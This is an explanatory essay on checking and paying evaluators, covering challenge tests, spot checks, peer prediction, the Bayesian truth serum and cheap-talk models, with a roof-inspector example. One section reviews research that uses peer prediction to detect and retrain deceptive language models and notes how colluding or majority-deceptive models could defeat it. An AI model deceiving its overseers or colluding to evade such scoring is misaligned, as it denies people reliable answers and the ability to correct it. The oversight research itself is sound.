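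In the experiment with strings, the task was unknown in the sense that o3-mini worked from the rubric for the known task while the verifier applied a different one. A low success rate therefore shows that the evaluator and the verifier are using different criteria. This is useful to know, but an honest and careful evaluator with the wrong instructions would fail too.

Results for weaker models are less clear. GPT-4o's success rate was 6.6% on the strings in the known task and 34.1% on those in the unknown task, in a run where the algorithm kept no failed label. A DeepSeek model and a small Qwen model also did slightly better on the unknown task. All three models labelled the known task poorly, so their low success rates there are reasonable, but an agent that compared GPT-4o's two rates would trust the model more on the task for which the model had the wrong rubric.

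The best evidence for the method comes from West Frisian, where the challenges separated a weaker evaluator from a stronger one when both had the correct rubric. The Qwen model, which has no known competence in the language, passed the challenges on only about 35% of the items, compared with 87% for GPT-4.1.

#### How often would a liar pass?

De Wynter claims that a lying evaluator survives *r* rounds with probability (1/4)ʳ, which is 1 in 64 for three rounds. In the appendix proof, the liar can prepare an item that meets one of the challenges but not both. De Wynter argues that each challenge comes up with probability 1/2, so the liar's chance of getting lucky in a round is 1/4. This appears to be a 1/2 chance of facing the challenge the liar didn't prepare for, times a 1/2 chance of passing it by luck.

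That leaves out the rounds in which the verifier picks the challenge he did prepare for, which he passes for certain. If *q* is his chance of passing the other one by luck, then

$$P(\text{pass one round})=\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12\times q\;\geq\;\tfrac12$$

| Chance of passing the unprepared challenge | Chance of passing one round | Chance of surviving three rounds | Rounds needed to get down to 1 in 64 |
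|---|---|---|---|
| de Wynter's bound | 25% | 1.6% | 3 |
| *q* = 0 | 50% | 12.5% | 6 |
| *q* = 1/2 | 75% | 42% | 15 |

So the stated bound is too optimistic. Under the proof's own assumption about luck, the liar survives three rounds 42% of the time. The measured success rates on the unknown tasks with strings, 4.8% and 28%, are also well above 1.6%, but they don't refute the bound by themselves, because an evaluator with the wrong rubric may sometimes hit on an item that really is similar. The agent can make up for the weaker bound by running more rounds, but that won't catch an evaluator that can meet both challenges and still gets the labels wrong.

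#### What the rubric has to supply

Even a corrected bound depends on the rubric. De Wynter assumes that the rubric and the combining rule together fully determine the right label. A user who doesn't know the true criteria can write substitutes, but the guarantee then applies only to those. If the housing company's rubric covers only whether the tiles lie straight, the gutters are clear and the attic is dry, an inspector could pass every challenge without noticing a rotten beam.

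The verifier also has to apply the criteria correctly to both items. In the experiment with strings, the verifier was a program that had the true rubric. An agent with the true rubric is missing only the combining rule, and the challenges don't test whether the evaluator has that rule. If the agent has the rule too, it can label the items itself.

In the West Frisian experiment, the verifier and the evaluator were the same language model. The verifier had to interpret criteria such as whether an answer was grammatical, so the two could misapply a criterion in the same way and still match perfectly. De Wynter chose their instructions by testing options on the known task, using labels from four native speakers of West Frisian.

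## Can an evaluator be paid so that honesty is its best choice?

Knowing how accurate an inspector is doesn't help the housing company much if he doesn't report what he saw. He may also skip the inspection to avoid climbing a ladder, or a roofer may offer him money to report nothing wrong. But the company sets his pay, so it can look for a payment that leaves him better off when he examines the roof and tells the truth.

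### Occasional checks

Suppose a roofer offers the inspector 200 for a false "yes". The agent has workmen open one roof in ten, chosen at random, and fines the inspector if his verdict was wrong. Let *B* be his gain from the lie, *c* the probability of a check and *F* the fine. The lie costs him *cF* on average, so honesty pays when

$$cF\ge B$$

With these numbers the fine must be at least 2,000. If the agent opens only one roof in a hundred, it must be 20,000.

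In theory, a large enough fine makes up for very few checks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spot Check Equivalence* that this rarely works in practice, because most real schemes can't take money from the people they pay. If the agent can only withhold the inspector's fee of 150, a bribe of 200 leaves him better off even when the agent opens every roof to check. To deter him, the company would need to hold a deposit from him or offer him a job he'd be sorry to lose.

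The fine also falls on honest mistakes. Take the inspector with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and suppose half the roofs are good. When a roof looks bad to him, it really is bad with probability 0.875. If the agent fines every wrong verdict, a "yes" on that roof is wrong seven times in eight and a "no" one time in eight, so lying raises his expected fine by only 0.75*cF*. The fine has to rise from 2,000 to about 2,670. He is also wrong about 20% of roofs when he does his best, which costs him about 53 per roof in fines, and the company has to add that to his fee or he will find other work. (Fining only false approvals doesn't solve this, because he could avoid every fine by rejecting every roof.)

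### Paying for agreement

If nobody can open a roof to check an inspector's verdict, the agent can send a second inspector and pay both whenever their verdicts match. The ESP Game is a simple scheme of this kind. Two strangers look at the same picture and score points when they type the same word, which produces labels for the picture. In *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, Waggoner and Chen call the game a great practical success and ask why it works with so few assumptions.

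With only two possible verdicts, though, paying for agreement is easy to exploit. Suppose half the roofs are good and each inspector is right 80% of the time when he looks carefully. If their errors are independent, they agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the roofs. If they both say "good" every time, they agree on 100% of the roofs without inspecting any.

The scheme can also fail without collusion. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, consider a buyer who has a bad experience with a seller whom everyone else has praised. She still expects the next buyer to be satisfied, so if she is paid for agreeing, she will hide her complaint.

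### Peer prediction

In a 2005 journal paper, Miller and colleagues proposed a way to remove that second problem, which they called *peer prediction*. The term now covers any scheme that pays evaluators based on how their reports relate to other evaluators' reports and doesn't require knowing the right answers.

Their worked example can be adapted to tenants rating a roofer who is equally likely to be skilled or careless. A tenant's roof stays dry 85% of the time if he is skilled and 45% of the time if he is careless. A tenant with a dry roof puts the chance that the next tenant's roof is dry at 0.71. A tenant whose roof leaks thinks the roofer is probably careless, but she still puts that chance at 0.54, so she would say "dry" if she were paid for agreeing with the next tenant.

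Under peer prediction, the agent turns each report into a forecast of the next tenant's report. "Leak" becomes a forecast of 54% for "dry", and "dry" becomes a forecast of 71%. The agent then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule, one that forecasters can't expect to beat by misstating their belief. Here it is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what the next tenant actually said. The tenant with the leak expects

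$$\text{"leak": }\;0.54\ln 0.54+0.46\ln 0.46=-0.69\qquad\text{"dry": }\;0.54\ln 0.71+0.46\ln 0.29=-0.75$$

so she does better by telling the truth. She doesn't have to calculate anything herself, provided that she trusts the agent to do it properly.

The scheme works only if the agent knows the 85%, the 45% and the even odds, perhaps from past ratings, and the tenants share those beliefs. For a roofer of a given skill, the tenants' experiences must be independent of one another. Each possible experience must also lead a tenant to a different expectation about the next tenant's, a condition that Miller and colleagues call *stochastic relevance*. Finally, each tenant must care only about her average payment and believe that the others are honest.

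Under these conditions, honesty is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by being the only one to change. But it isn't the only equilibrium. If every tenant always says "dry", each scores ln 0.71 = −0.34, and a tenant who alone says "leak" scores −0.62. Honest tenants average −0.63, so in this example tenants earn more by agreeing to tell the agent nothing than by being honest.

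A tenant also earns only slightly more by being honest, so the agent would have to pay roughly 3,000 per point of score to outweigh a bribe of 200. A tenant who truthfully said "dry" would then lose about 2,700 whenever the next tenant happened to have a leak. The agent avoids the cost of opening roofs, but has to let large payments depend on a neighbour's luck.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) removed the need for the agent to know everyone's beliefs in advance. According to Lehmann (2024), who reviewed the field, its purpose was to obtain honest answers where "objective truth is unknowable". Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. A respondent who chose answer *k* scores

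$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}+\alpha\sum_{j}\bar x_j\ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}$$

Here $\bar x_j$ is the share of people who gave answer *j*, $\bar y_j$ is the geometric average of everyone's predictions of that share, $y_j$ is the respondent's own prediction and α is a positive weight. The first part rewards respondents whose answer is more common than people predicted. The second part is a proper scoring rule for the prediction.

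People who hold an opinion usually think it is more common than other people do. The tenant with a leak predicts 46% leaks, while a tenant with a dry roof predicts 29%. The tenant with the leak therefore expects the average prediction to be too low, which would make "leak" surprisingly common. If a very large number of tenants all answer honestly, the first part of the score is as follows.

| Roofer | "Dry": actual / predicted | "Leak": actual / predicted | Score for "dry" | Score for "leak" |
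|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 85% / 68% | 15% / 31% | +0.22 | −0.73 |
| Careless | 45% / 61% | 55% / 37% | −0.30 | +0.38 |

The tenant with a leak is 79% sure that the roofer is careless, so she expects +0.15 if she reports "leak" and −0.19 if she reports "dry". A tenant with a dry roof is 65% sure that the roofer is skilled, so he expects +0.04 if he reports "dry" and −0.34 if he reports "leak". Both tenants therefore do best by reporting truthfully.

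The respondents must still share the same starting beliefs, but the agent no longer has to know what those beliefs are. The guarantee also requires a crowd so large that no single answer shifts the totals. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) exclude the serum from their comparison in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* because, strictly speaking, it needs infinitely many respondents. Later variants work with as few as three.

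If all the tenants say "dry" and predict that everyone will, each scores zero. With α = 1, the scores always add up to zero, so the tenants can't raise their total by colluding. But they can still save effort by agreeing to say "dry" without looking at the ceiling.

### Subtracting the agreement that means nothing

A third approach still pays for agreement but subtracts what the inspectors could earn without knowing anything about the roof. In a scheme that Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh published in 2013, the agent pays the two inspectors for how often they agree about the same roof, minus how often one inspector's verdict on one roof matches the other's verdict on a different roof.

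The two honest inspectors agree on 68% of shared roofs. On different roofs they agree 50% of the time, since the roofs' conditions are unrelated. Their reward is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 per roof. If both always say "good", they agree 100% of the time on shared roofs and on different roofs, so they earn nothing. An inspector who always says "good" while his colleague works honestly also earns nothing, because they agree half the time in either case.

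In general, if θ is the share of good roofs and the inspectors' errors are independent, the reward is

$$2\theta(1-\theta)\,J_1J_2$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the two men's values of Youden's *J* (sensitivity + specificity − 1). An inspector who improves from 80% to 90% accuracy raises the reward from 0.18 to 0.24, so the scheme pays for care as well as honesty. Two inspectors who both report the opposite of what they see also earn 0.18, however, because agreement alone can't tell right from reversed.

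This payment scheme works poorly when nearly all the roofs are alike. If 95% are good, the same two honest inspectors earn only 0.034 per roof. Over 100 shared roofs, luck typically moves the average by about twice that much, so a careful inspector may well earn less than a lazy one.

### Something easier to agree on

Suppose the two inspectors agree to say "good" at every even-numbered house and "bad" at every odd-numbered one. Their reports match on 100% of shared roofs and 50% of different ones, so they earn 0.50 per roof, nearly three times the honest reward. Subtracting chance agreement doesn't stop this, because the house number varies from roof to roof, just as the roof's condition does.

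Gao and colleagues argue against peer prediction by pointing to easily observed signals like this one. Earlier papers had assumed that each evaluator learns only one thing about each item. In practice, students grading an essay can all see its length and spelling mistakes at a glance. If the agent looks only at reports and doesn't know beforehand how the useful observations are distributed, it can't tell which signal people are reporting. They prove that for any scheme with these limits, there are situations in which everyone is better off reporting the easily observed signal.

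As a remedy, they propose comparing some reports with a trusted evaluator's, then ask whether peer prediction still helps once the agent has these spot checks. To illustrate their answer, suppose an honest roof inspection takes effort worth 0.03 points. When the agent opens a roof to check it, it pays the inspector for matching the truth, minus the rate at which his verdict on one roof matches the truth about another. An honest inspector earns an average of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 points per opened roof, and one who bases his verdicts on house numbers earns nothing.

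With spot checks alone, the agent pays a fixed amount for every roof that it doesn't open. Honest work then pays if the probability of a check, *p*, satisfies

$$0.3\,p\ge0.03\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\ge10\%$$

This is the deterrence inequality again, with saved effort in place of a bribe. It holds whatever the other inspector does.

Now suppose the agent pays for agreement on the unopened roofs. Two honest men earn 0.18 on each of those and two house-number readers earn 0.50. For honesty to be the better arrangement for both,

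$$0.3\,p+0.18\,(1-p)-0.03\ge0.5\,(1-p)\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\ge56\%$$

Adding peer prediction therefore increases the number of roofs the agent must open, because the reward for matching the truth now has to outweigh the reward the agent pays for useless agreement. If the agent pays ten times as much for matching the truth on opened roofs, the share it must open falls to 1% with spot checks alone and about 11% with peer prediction added.

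In a paper subtitled "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse", Gao and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this ordering holds for all the schemes of this type that they knew of. They also report that a peer-grading system that relies on spot checks by teaching assistants worked well over three years of a large course. Two of them developed that system with another colleague.

#### A reply

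Xu and colleagues set out to "refute, or at least qualify" that subtitle. They trace the result to three assumptions. The first is that payments add up item by item, which rules out tournaments that pay people by rank. The second is that the payment for a checked report is fixed, although a larger payment would make up for fewer checks. The third is that people who make no effort all see exactly the same easily observed signal.

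In one simulation, 50 workers labelled 500 items, with error rates taken from a real labelling task, and were paid through a tournament. Each scheme was rated by the share of items the agent would have to check to motivate the workers equally well. At a moderately high level of effort, that share was slightly under 50% for several schemes that correct for chance agreement, and over 60% for plain agreement.

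That last result shows how much depends on the third assumption. Anyone can exploit plain agreement by always saying "good", but it did well here because the simulated workers chose only how hard to work and then honestly reported what they saw. Xu and colleagues also found that peer prediction did poorly at low effort, since a careful worker's score then depends on comparison with careless ones. They concede that signals that take little effort to obtain may make "a very strong critique", and give the example of people who label chatbot answers and find it much easier to judge whether an answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true.

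An agent should therefore ask what its evaluators could agree on without doing the work. If they can't communicate and have nothing obvious to coordinate on, peer prediction may save the agent many checks. Written answers nearly always have an obvious feature to coordinate on, such as length or confidence, so for those the agent has good reason to pay for spot checks.

### Do people report honestly under these schemes?

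The experimental evidence is mixed and rather limited. Gao and colleagues count three studies in which people reported truthfully. In one of them, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) surveyed psychologists about questionable research practices and gave them incentives to tell the truth. Such results are hard to interpret because nobody knows the respondents' true answers.

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues reported what they described as the first controlled online experiment on a peer prediction scheme. Participants played a game together in real time over many rounds and settled on coordinated reports that carried no information. The repetition matters because people who face the same payment rule many times have time to discover what it rewards. An inspector who works for the company every week is in a similar position, and an LLM that a developer trains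 on millions of such payments is even more so.

The schemes are also hard to explain to participants. Lehmann argues that this complexity is one reason there have been so few experiments, and that simpler schemes may be easier to test and use. If a tenant doesn't understand the payment rule, they may tell the truth out of habit, so their honesty is weak evidence that the incentive works. Tenants who partly understand the rule may decide it is safest to give the answer they expect from everyone else.

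### Peer prediction for language models

Language models can't be put off by a complicated rule in the same way, because a developer can use the payment directly as a training signal. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tried this in a paper from January 2026. Several models, the *participants*, answer the same question. A separate and possibly much weaker model then scores the answers. (The paper calls it the expert, but *scorer* is less confusing here, since it may know less than any participant.)

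In their slides, Qiu and colleagues use a puzzle to introduce the idea that knowing the right answer helps people predict others' mistakes. The audience must say how many turns a circle of radius 1 makes as it rolls all the way around a circle of radius 3, then guess what a random person in the room would answer. The right answer is four, but three is tempting. Someone who knows it is four can often guess that other people will say three, while someone who believes it is three has no reason to expect anyone to say four.

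#### How the scoring works

Let $A_s$ be the answer of the participant whose score the agent wants (the *source*), and $A_t$ the answer of another participant (the *target*). The score of *s* is

$$S_s=\sum_{t}\sum_{j}\Big[\log P_j(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P_j(A_t)\Big]$$

where $P_j$ is the probability that scorer *j* gives to the target's exact text. For each pair of participants, the calculation runs as follows.

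1. The scorer reads three earlier questions with the source's and the target's answers, to learn how the two tend to answer.
2. It reads the new question and the source's answer, and the program records how probable the scorer finds the target's actual answer.
3. The program repeats this without showing any of the source's answers.
4. The difference between the two log-probabilities goes to the source.

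Suppose the scorer gives the target's answer a probability of 2% before reading the source's answer and 5% after. The source earns ln 2.5 = 0.92. If a misleading answer instead lowers the probability to 1%, the source loses 0.69. Real probabilities are far smaller because the answers are hundreds of words long. Every participant takes a turn as both source and target, and the scorer can also be rewarded for giving accurate probabilities.

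#### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem assumes that all participants and scorers share the same prior beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. Under that assumption, honest answering is a Nash equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. The proof uses the fact that an honest participant's expected score equals the *mutual information* between its answer and the others', which measures how much its answer reveals about theirs. A participant can't increase that amount by altering its answer without learning anything new.

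However, if all the participants consistently swapped "true" and "false", their answers would be just as informative about each other and would earn the same payment. The theorem also assumes that each participant has only its own private answer to work with. It doesn't cover coordination on a second signal that takes less effort to obtain, so it doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, whose objection assumes that such coordination is possible.

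The second theorem drops the shared beliefs. The participants and scorers may have different priors, as long as all of these come independently from one population and don't differ without limit. The bound $I_0$ limits how strongly two participants' answers can be linked, and $L_0$ limits how far two priors can disagree about a participant's answer. Honest answering is then approximately an equilibrium, so that no one can gain more than ε on average by lying, with probability 1 − δ, if the number of participants and the number of scorers are both at least

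$$\frac{16K}{\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{K}{\epsilon}+\frac{N}{\delta}\right)$$

where *K* is the sum of the two bounds and *N* is the number of possible answers.

This condition is demanding. With $I_0=L_0=1$, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and four possible answers, it requires about 1,500 participants and as many scorers. If the possible answers are texts of up to about a thousand characters, a case Qiu and colleagues mention, the same constants give about 1.6 million. Their proof refers to a version of the condition with ε² in place of ε, which would make these numbers even larger. Smaller groups may still do well, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But the proof does not cover the experiments, which used only a handful of models.

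#### Retraining a deceptive model

The 37,079 questions covered 85 domains and came from existing tests of mathematics, science, law, medicine and other subjects. Qiu and colleagues rewrote them to require free-form answers and used the answer keys only to measure accuracy afterwards.

Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to undo the damage without using correct answers. Four copies of the original model answered the questions, one of them under instructions to deceive. SmolLM-135M, which has 0.135 billion parameters, about one-sixtieth as many as the Llama model, scored the answers. The researchers used these scores to make 120,000 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer, and trained the deceptive model to prefer the high-scoring one.

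The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also did better than the same procedure with ratings from an ordinary LLM judge, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters. This is impressive for such a small scorer, but three of the four models that supplied the answers were honest, and retraining on answers from mostly deceptive models would be a harder test.

#### Telling honest answers from deceptive ones

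In a second set of experiments, Qiu and colleagues told some copies of one model to answer honestly and the rest to give false but extremely convincing answers. Small models then either rated the answers from 1 to 10 or served as scorers for peer prediction.

The judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, which can happen when a judge rates lies above the truth. Peer prediction still separated honest from deceptive answers when the participants were more than 100 times as large as the scorer, and it generally worked better as the size gap grew.

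Qiu and colleagues explain this with the example of a juror who hears an informant. A capable juror can work out most of the case alone, so the informant's honesty has little effect on his predictions. A weak juror depends on the informant, so a lie does more damage to his predictions and to the liar's score.

The pattern is less regular in the detailed results. When an honest and a deceptive copy of Qwen2.5-7B answered the same question, the honest copy got the higher score 80% of the time with a scorer of 0.5 billion parameters, 77% with 1.5 billion, 44% (worse than chance) with 3 billion, and 74% with 7 billion.

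Qiu and colleagues also tested for correctness, which is different from honesty. They measured how scores correlated with whether an answer was right, in participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of the scorer or judge, in billions of parameters | Correlation of peer prediction scores with correctness | Correlation of an LLM judge's ratings with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
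| 0.36 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Even a useful score tends to correlate only weakly with a right-or-wrong outcome, as the paper points out, so the sign of the correlation matters more than its size. With a peer prediction scorer of 7 billion parameters, wrong answers tended to earn higher scores than right ones, while a judge of that size did better than any peer prediction scorer. An agent that already has a model as capable as the ones being evaluated should probably use that model as a judge.

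How closely average scores followed average accuracy also depended on the subject. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

#### How far the results carry

Most of the deception came from instructions or from training on false answers. Qiu and colleagues also tested MisleadLM, a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human approval, and found the same trend. None of these models was trying to defeat peer prediction. The models used as participants and scorers date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest, with 405 billion parameters, was used only in a comparison of stronger and weaker models. No independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026.

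The theorems assume that one participant lies while the others are honest, and Qiu and colleagues say they don't cover collusion. In their experiments with four participants and a scorer of 7 billion parameters, the deceivers scored higher than the honest models once they made up half the group. With a scorer of 0.36 billion parameters, the honest models still scored higher when half the group was deceptive, but results were inconsistent when three of the four were. Each deceiver was following the same instruction to lie, without colluding. Copies of one model that had learned to recognise each other's wording could presumably do better, much as the inspectors did with house numbers.

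Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing a scorer by trying several models on a small set of tasks with known answers and keeping the one that works best. An agent that skipped this step could reward dishonesty, since the results changed greatly between a scorer with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 3 billion.

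## What is a report worth when the evaluator gains from being believed?

Checks and payments work best on an inspector who cares only about money. Many evaluators also care how the agent uses their report. Suppose the housing company's inspector recommends how much to budget for repairing a roof. Tenants blame him for leaks, but he doesn't pay for the tiles, so he wants the company to spend somewhat more than it would like. Nobody has bribed him, and he agrees with the company that worse roofs need bigger budgets.

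*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much an evaluator who gains from being believed can credibly say. In its model the report is *cheap talk*, meaning that the evaluator gives up nothing to make it and the listener can't verify it.

Let *t* be the cost of the repair the roof needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means 10,000. Before the inspection, the company's software agent considers all values of *t* equally likely. The agent then sets a budget *y*. The company loses (*y* − *t*)², so it wants the budget to match the need. The inspector loses (*y* − *t* − *b*)², so he wants the budget to exceed the need by *b*, his bias. If *b* = 0.1, he always wants 1,000 more than the repair needs, and the agent knows this.

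The inspector can't credibly report an exact figure. If the agent takes his figure at face value, he will add 0.1 to the truth. If the agent subtracts 0.1 from his figure, he will add 0.2.

### Why a vaguer report can be honest

A less precise report can work. A 2025 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare derives the simplest case, in which the inspector says only whether the cost is below or above a cutoff *c*.

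1. If he says "below", the agent knows only that the cost lies between 0 and *c*, so it budgets the midpoint, *c*/2. If he says "above", it budgets (1 + *c*)/2.
2. An inspector who finds a cost of exactly *c* must be indifferent between the two words. If he preferred "above", so would an inspector who found slightly less than *c*, and that inspector would lie.
3. At *c* his ideal budget is *c* + *b*. Since he dislikes errors in either direction equally, he is indifferent only if *c* + *b* is halfway between the two budgets.

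$$c+b=\frac12\left(\frac{c}{2}+\frac{1+c}{2}\right)\quad\Rightarrow\quad c=\frac12-2b$$

With *b* = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3 and the budgets are 0.15 and 0.65. An inspector who finds a cost of 0.25 wants a budget of 0.35. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he truthfully says "below". An inspector who finds a cost of 0.35 wants a budget of 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so he truthfully says "above".

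A cutoff in the middle of the scale would fail because the budgets would be 0.25 and 0.75. An inspector who found 0.45 would want 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, so he would falsely say "above". Moving the cutoff down to 0.3 makes "above" cover such a wide range that the resulting budget is too high even for him in borderline cases. It also makes "below", the report that goes against his interest, the more precise one.

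The cutoff reaches zero at *b* = 0.25. If the inspector's bias is that large or larger, he can say nothing credible, and the agent budgets 0.5 whatever he reports. With a smaller bias he can name more ranges. Each range has to be 4*b* longer than the one below it, so *k* ranges fit on the scale only if 2*bk*(*k* − 1) is less than 1. He can therefore name three ranges only if his bias is below 1/12, so an inspector with a bias of 0.1 can name only two.

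| Inspector's bias *b* | Most precise credible report | Company's typical budgeting error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | nothing | 2,900 |
| 0.1 | below or above 0.3 | 1,800 |
| 0.05 | below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47 | 1,300 |
| 0.01 | one of seven ranges | 600 |

Less precise reports are also possible. The inspector has no reason to choose his words carefully if the agent ignores him, and if his words are random, the agent is right to ignore them. Both sides do better with the most precise report available.

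The inspector's bias hurts him as well. He would prefer to commit to reporting exact figures, because the budget would then always be only 1,000 below his ideal. The company would also gain if it could commit to granting whatever he asks for. It would overspend by 1,000 every time, but that is less than its typical error of 1,800. Accepting a small, known bias can therefore lead to smaller errors than guarding against it.

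To interpret "above", the agent has to know the direction and rough size of the inspector's bias. Suppose it assumes a bias of 0.1 when the real figure is 0.3. The inspector now says "above" whenever the cost exceeds 0.1, and the cost in those cases averages 0.55. The agent budgets 0.65, so it overspends by 1,000 on average.

The two sides must also want the same thing to some extent. In the lecture's example, a firm asks job applicants how good they are. They all want to look as good as possible, so they all give the same answer. An inspector who wants every roof accepted, whatever its condition, would likewise give every roof the same report.

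### Honest until it matters

Often the agent doesn't know whether the evaluator is biased. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies a listener who is unsure of an informant's motives and can judge them only by the informant's actions. Informants become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, but disloyal informants can do the same until they have more to gain by exploiting their reputation than by keeping it.

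Suppose there is a 20% chance that the inspector secretly works for the roofer. The company has him check a garage roof first and a block of flats later. The roofer would gain 1,000 from a false approval of the garage and 20,000 from a false approval of the flats. Rain soon shows whether each verdict was right. Suppose also that inspectors make no honest mistakes, so the company permanently stops trusting an inspector after one wrong verdict.

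If the garage roof is bad, a disloyal inspector can gain 1,000 by approving it, but he then loses the chance to gain 20,000. He therefore rejects it, as a loyal inspector would, unless he thinks the chance of getting the bigger job is below 5%. A correct verdict thus has a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence of loyalty, and the probability that the inspector is disloyal stays at 20%. Ten more correct verdicts on garages wouldn't change that probability, and a disloyal inspector would still lie about the flats.

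Some disloyal inspectors may be impatient. If half of the disloyal inspectors would take the first 1,000 on offer, a clean record on garages lowers the probability of disloyalty from 20% to 11%. It then stays at 11% however many garages follow, because the only disloyal inspectors left are the patient ones.

A clean record on small jobs is therefore weak evidence about large ones. It may show that the inspector can recognise a bad roof, but it is evidence of loyalty only to the extent that a disloyal inspector would have found it worthwhile to lie on the small jobs.

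Disloyal evaluators are harder to detect when honest ones also make mistakes. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes a version of Sobel's model, by Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque, in which evaluators have imperfect information. If honest inspectors are wrong about 20% of roofs, a disloyal inspector who reports the opposite of what he sees is wrong about 80%. One wrong verdict then raises the probability that an inspector is disloyal only from 20% to 50%. A disloyal inspector can tell some lies, report accurately for a while to rebuild his reputation, and lie again.

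Sobel's theory also gives a reason for long relationships without binding contracts. If the inspector makes a profit of 150 per roof and expects 40 more roofs, he has 6,000 to lose. That is enough to deter a lie worth 1,000 but not one worth 20,000. The agent therefore needs to estimate what a false report on each job would be worth to anyone who might be influencing him. It should also arrange a separate check when that figure is far above anything in his record, or when he knows the job is his last.

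### When an honest adviser lies

Concern for reputation can distort an unbiased evaluator's reports too. Morris considers an adviser who wants what the decision-maker wants but might be mistaken for a biased one. His example is a social scientist who isn't racist and has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to fight racism. If she says so, the policy maker may take her for a racist and discount her later advice. She may therefore recommend a policy she thinks is wrong.

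Suppose the company believes with probability 0.8 that its inspector is honest. If he isn't, he is colluding with a tile merchant and always says "replace". Inspections are right 75% of the time, as in Morris's illustrations. Half of the roofs need replacing, and the company later learns which ones. If an honest inspector always reports what he finds, Morris's formulas give the following probabilities that the inspector is honest.

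| Report | If the roof turns out to be bad | If the roof turns out to be sound |
|---|---|---|
| "Replace" | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| "Keep" | 1 | 1 |

An inspector's reputation for honesty falls from 0.80 to 0.75 when he correctly says "replace". If he wrongly says "keep", he proves his honesty, because an inspector working for the merchant never says that. So an honest inspector who finds rot has a reason to say "keep" if he expects to advise on a more important roof later.

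With these numbers, the honest inspector has only a weak temptation to lie. Suppose the company spends in proportion to how likely it thinks rot is, and there is only one later decision. By Morris's formulas, the later decision must matter about 34 times as much as the present one before the honest inspector prefers to lie. If the company initially thinks the inspector is equally likely to be biased or honest, it must matter about 12 times as much. Morris notes that concern for reputation is certain to remove all information from the report only when the present decision is relatively unimportant. A long series of later decisions has mixed effects, and he gives no general rule for it.

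When the later decision matters enough, the company ends up learning nothing from the reports about either the roof or the inspector. As honest inspectors say "keep" more often, the company learns less from "keep", so saying it falsely does less harm. Saying "replace" becomes more suspicious, so the merchant's man gains little by it and starts to say "keep" as well.

The argument depends on everyone knowing which way a dishonest inspector would lean. In Sobel's model, the disloyal evaluator always wants the opposite of what the listener wants, so neither verdict looks suspicious and an honest evaluator can report freely. The same is true when there are only two possible reports and any bias is equally likely to go either way. An honest inspector can also report freely if he can prove afterwards what he saw, or if he never makes mistakes, since the company can then treat any wrong verdict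 as proof of bias.

Watching an inspector's reputation still makes biased inspectors behave better and helps the company identify them. Morris shows that these benefits may be larger or smaller than the harm from honest inspectors' lies. If the harm is larger, the company would do best to promise that it won't use reports on small jobs to decide whom to believe on large ones.

### Reports that come with proof

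The evaluators so far could say anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a second kind of model, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom introduced in 1981. There the evaluator can withhold information but can't lie, because others can verify whatever it reveals. (The paper itself deals with the ground between, where lying is possible but costly.)

Suppose the roofer's own inspector has a sealed test result that scores the roof from 0 to 1, and he wants the company to think as highly of the roof as possible. If he doesn't show it, a trusting agent might assume an average score of 0.5. But then every inspector with a score above 0.5 would show it, and the silent ones would average 0.25. Those with scores between 0.25 and 0.5 would then show theirs too, lowering the average of the silent ones to 0.125. The same reasoning repeats until only an inspector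 with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by showing it. A sceptical agent therefore assumes that a silent inspector has a score of 0, and so learns the score in every case, even though the inspector is completely biased and the agent could learn nothing from his word alone.

This breaks down if the inspector may have no result to show. If there is a 50% chance that no test took place, silence may only mean that there was no test, so every inspector with a score below about 0.41 can withhold it. Even if 90% of inspectors have a result, those with scores below 0.24 stay silent. The agent can deal with this by ordering the test itself, so that it knows a result exists.

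Proof may also be expensive. If showing the result costs the inspector as much as 0.1 points of score are worth to him, he keeps quiet whenever the score is below 0.2. The scores he withholds then average 0.1, so the agent would be wrong to treat silence as a score of zero.

A third problem is selection. Real test results can mislead if the evaluator reports only the favorable ones. If a bad roof passes a moisture test 5% of the time, an inspector who runs ten independent tests on it has a 40% chance of getting at least one pass to report. The agent needs proof of how many tests he ran, or it should name the test in advance.

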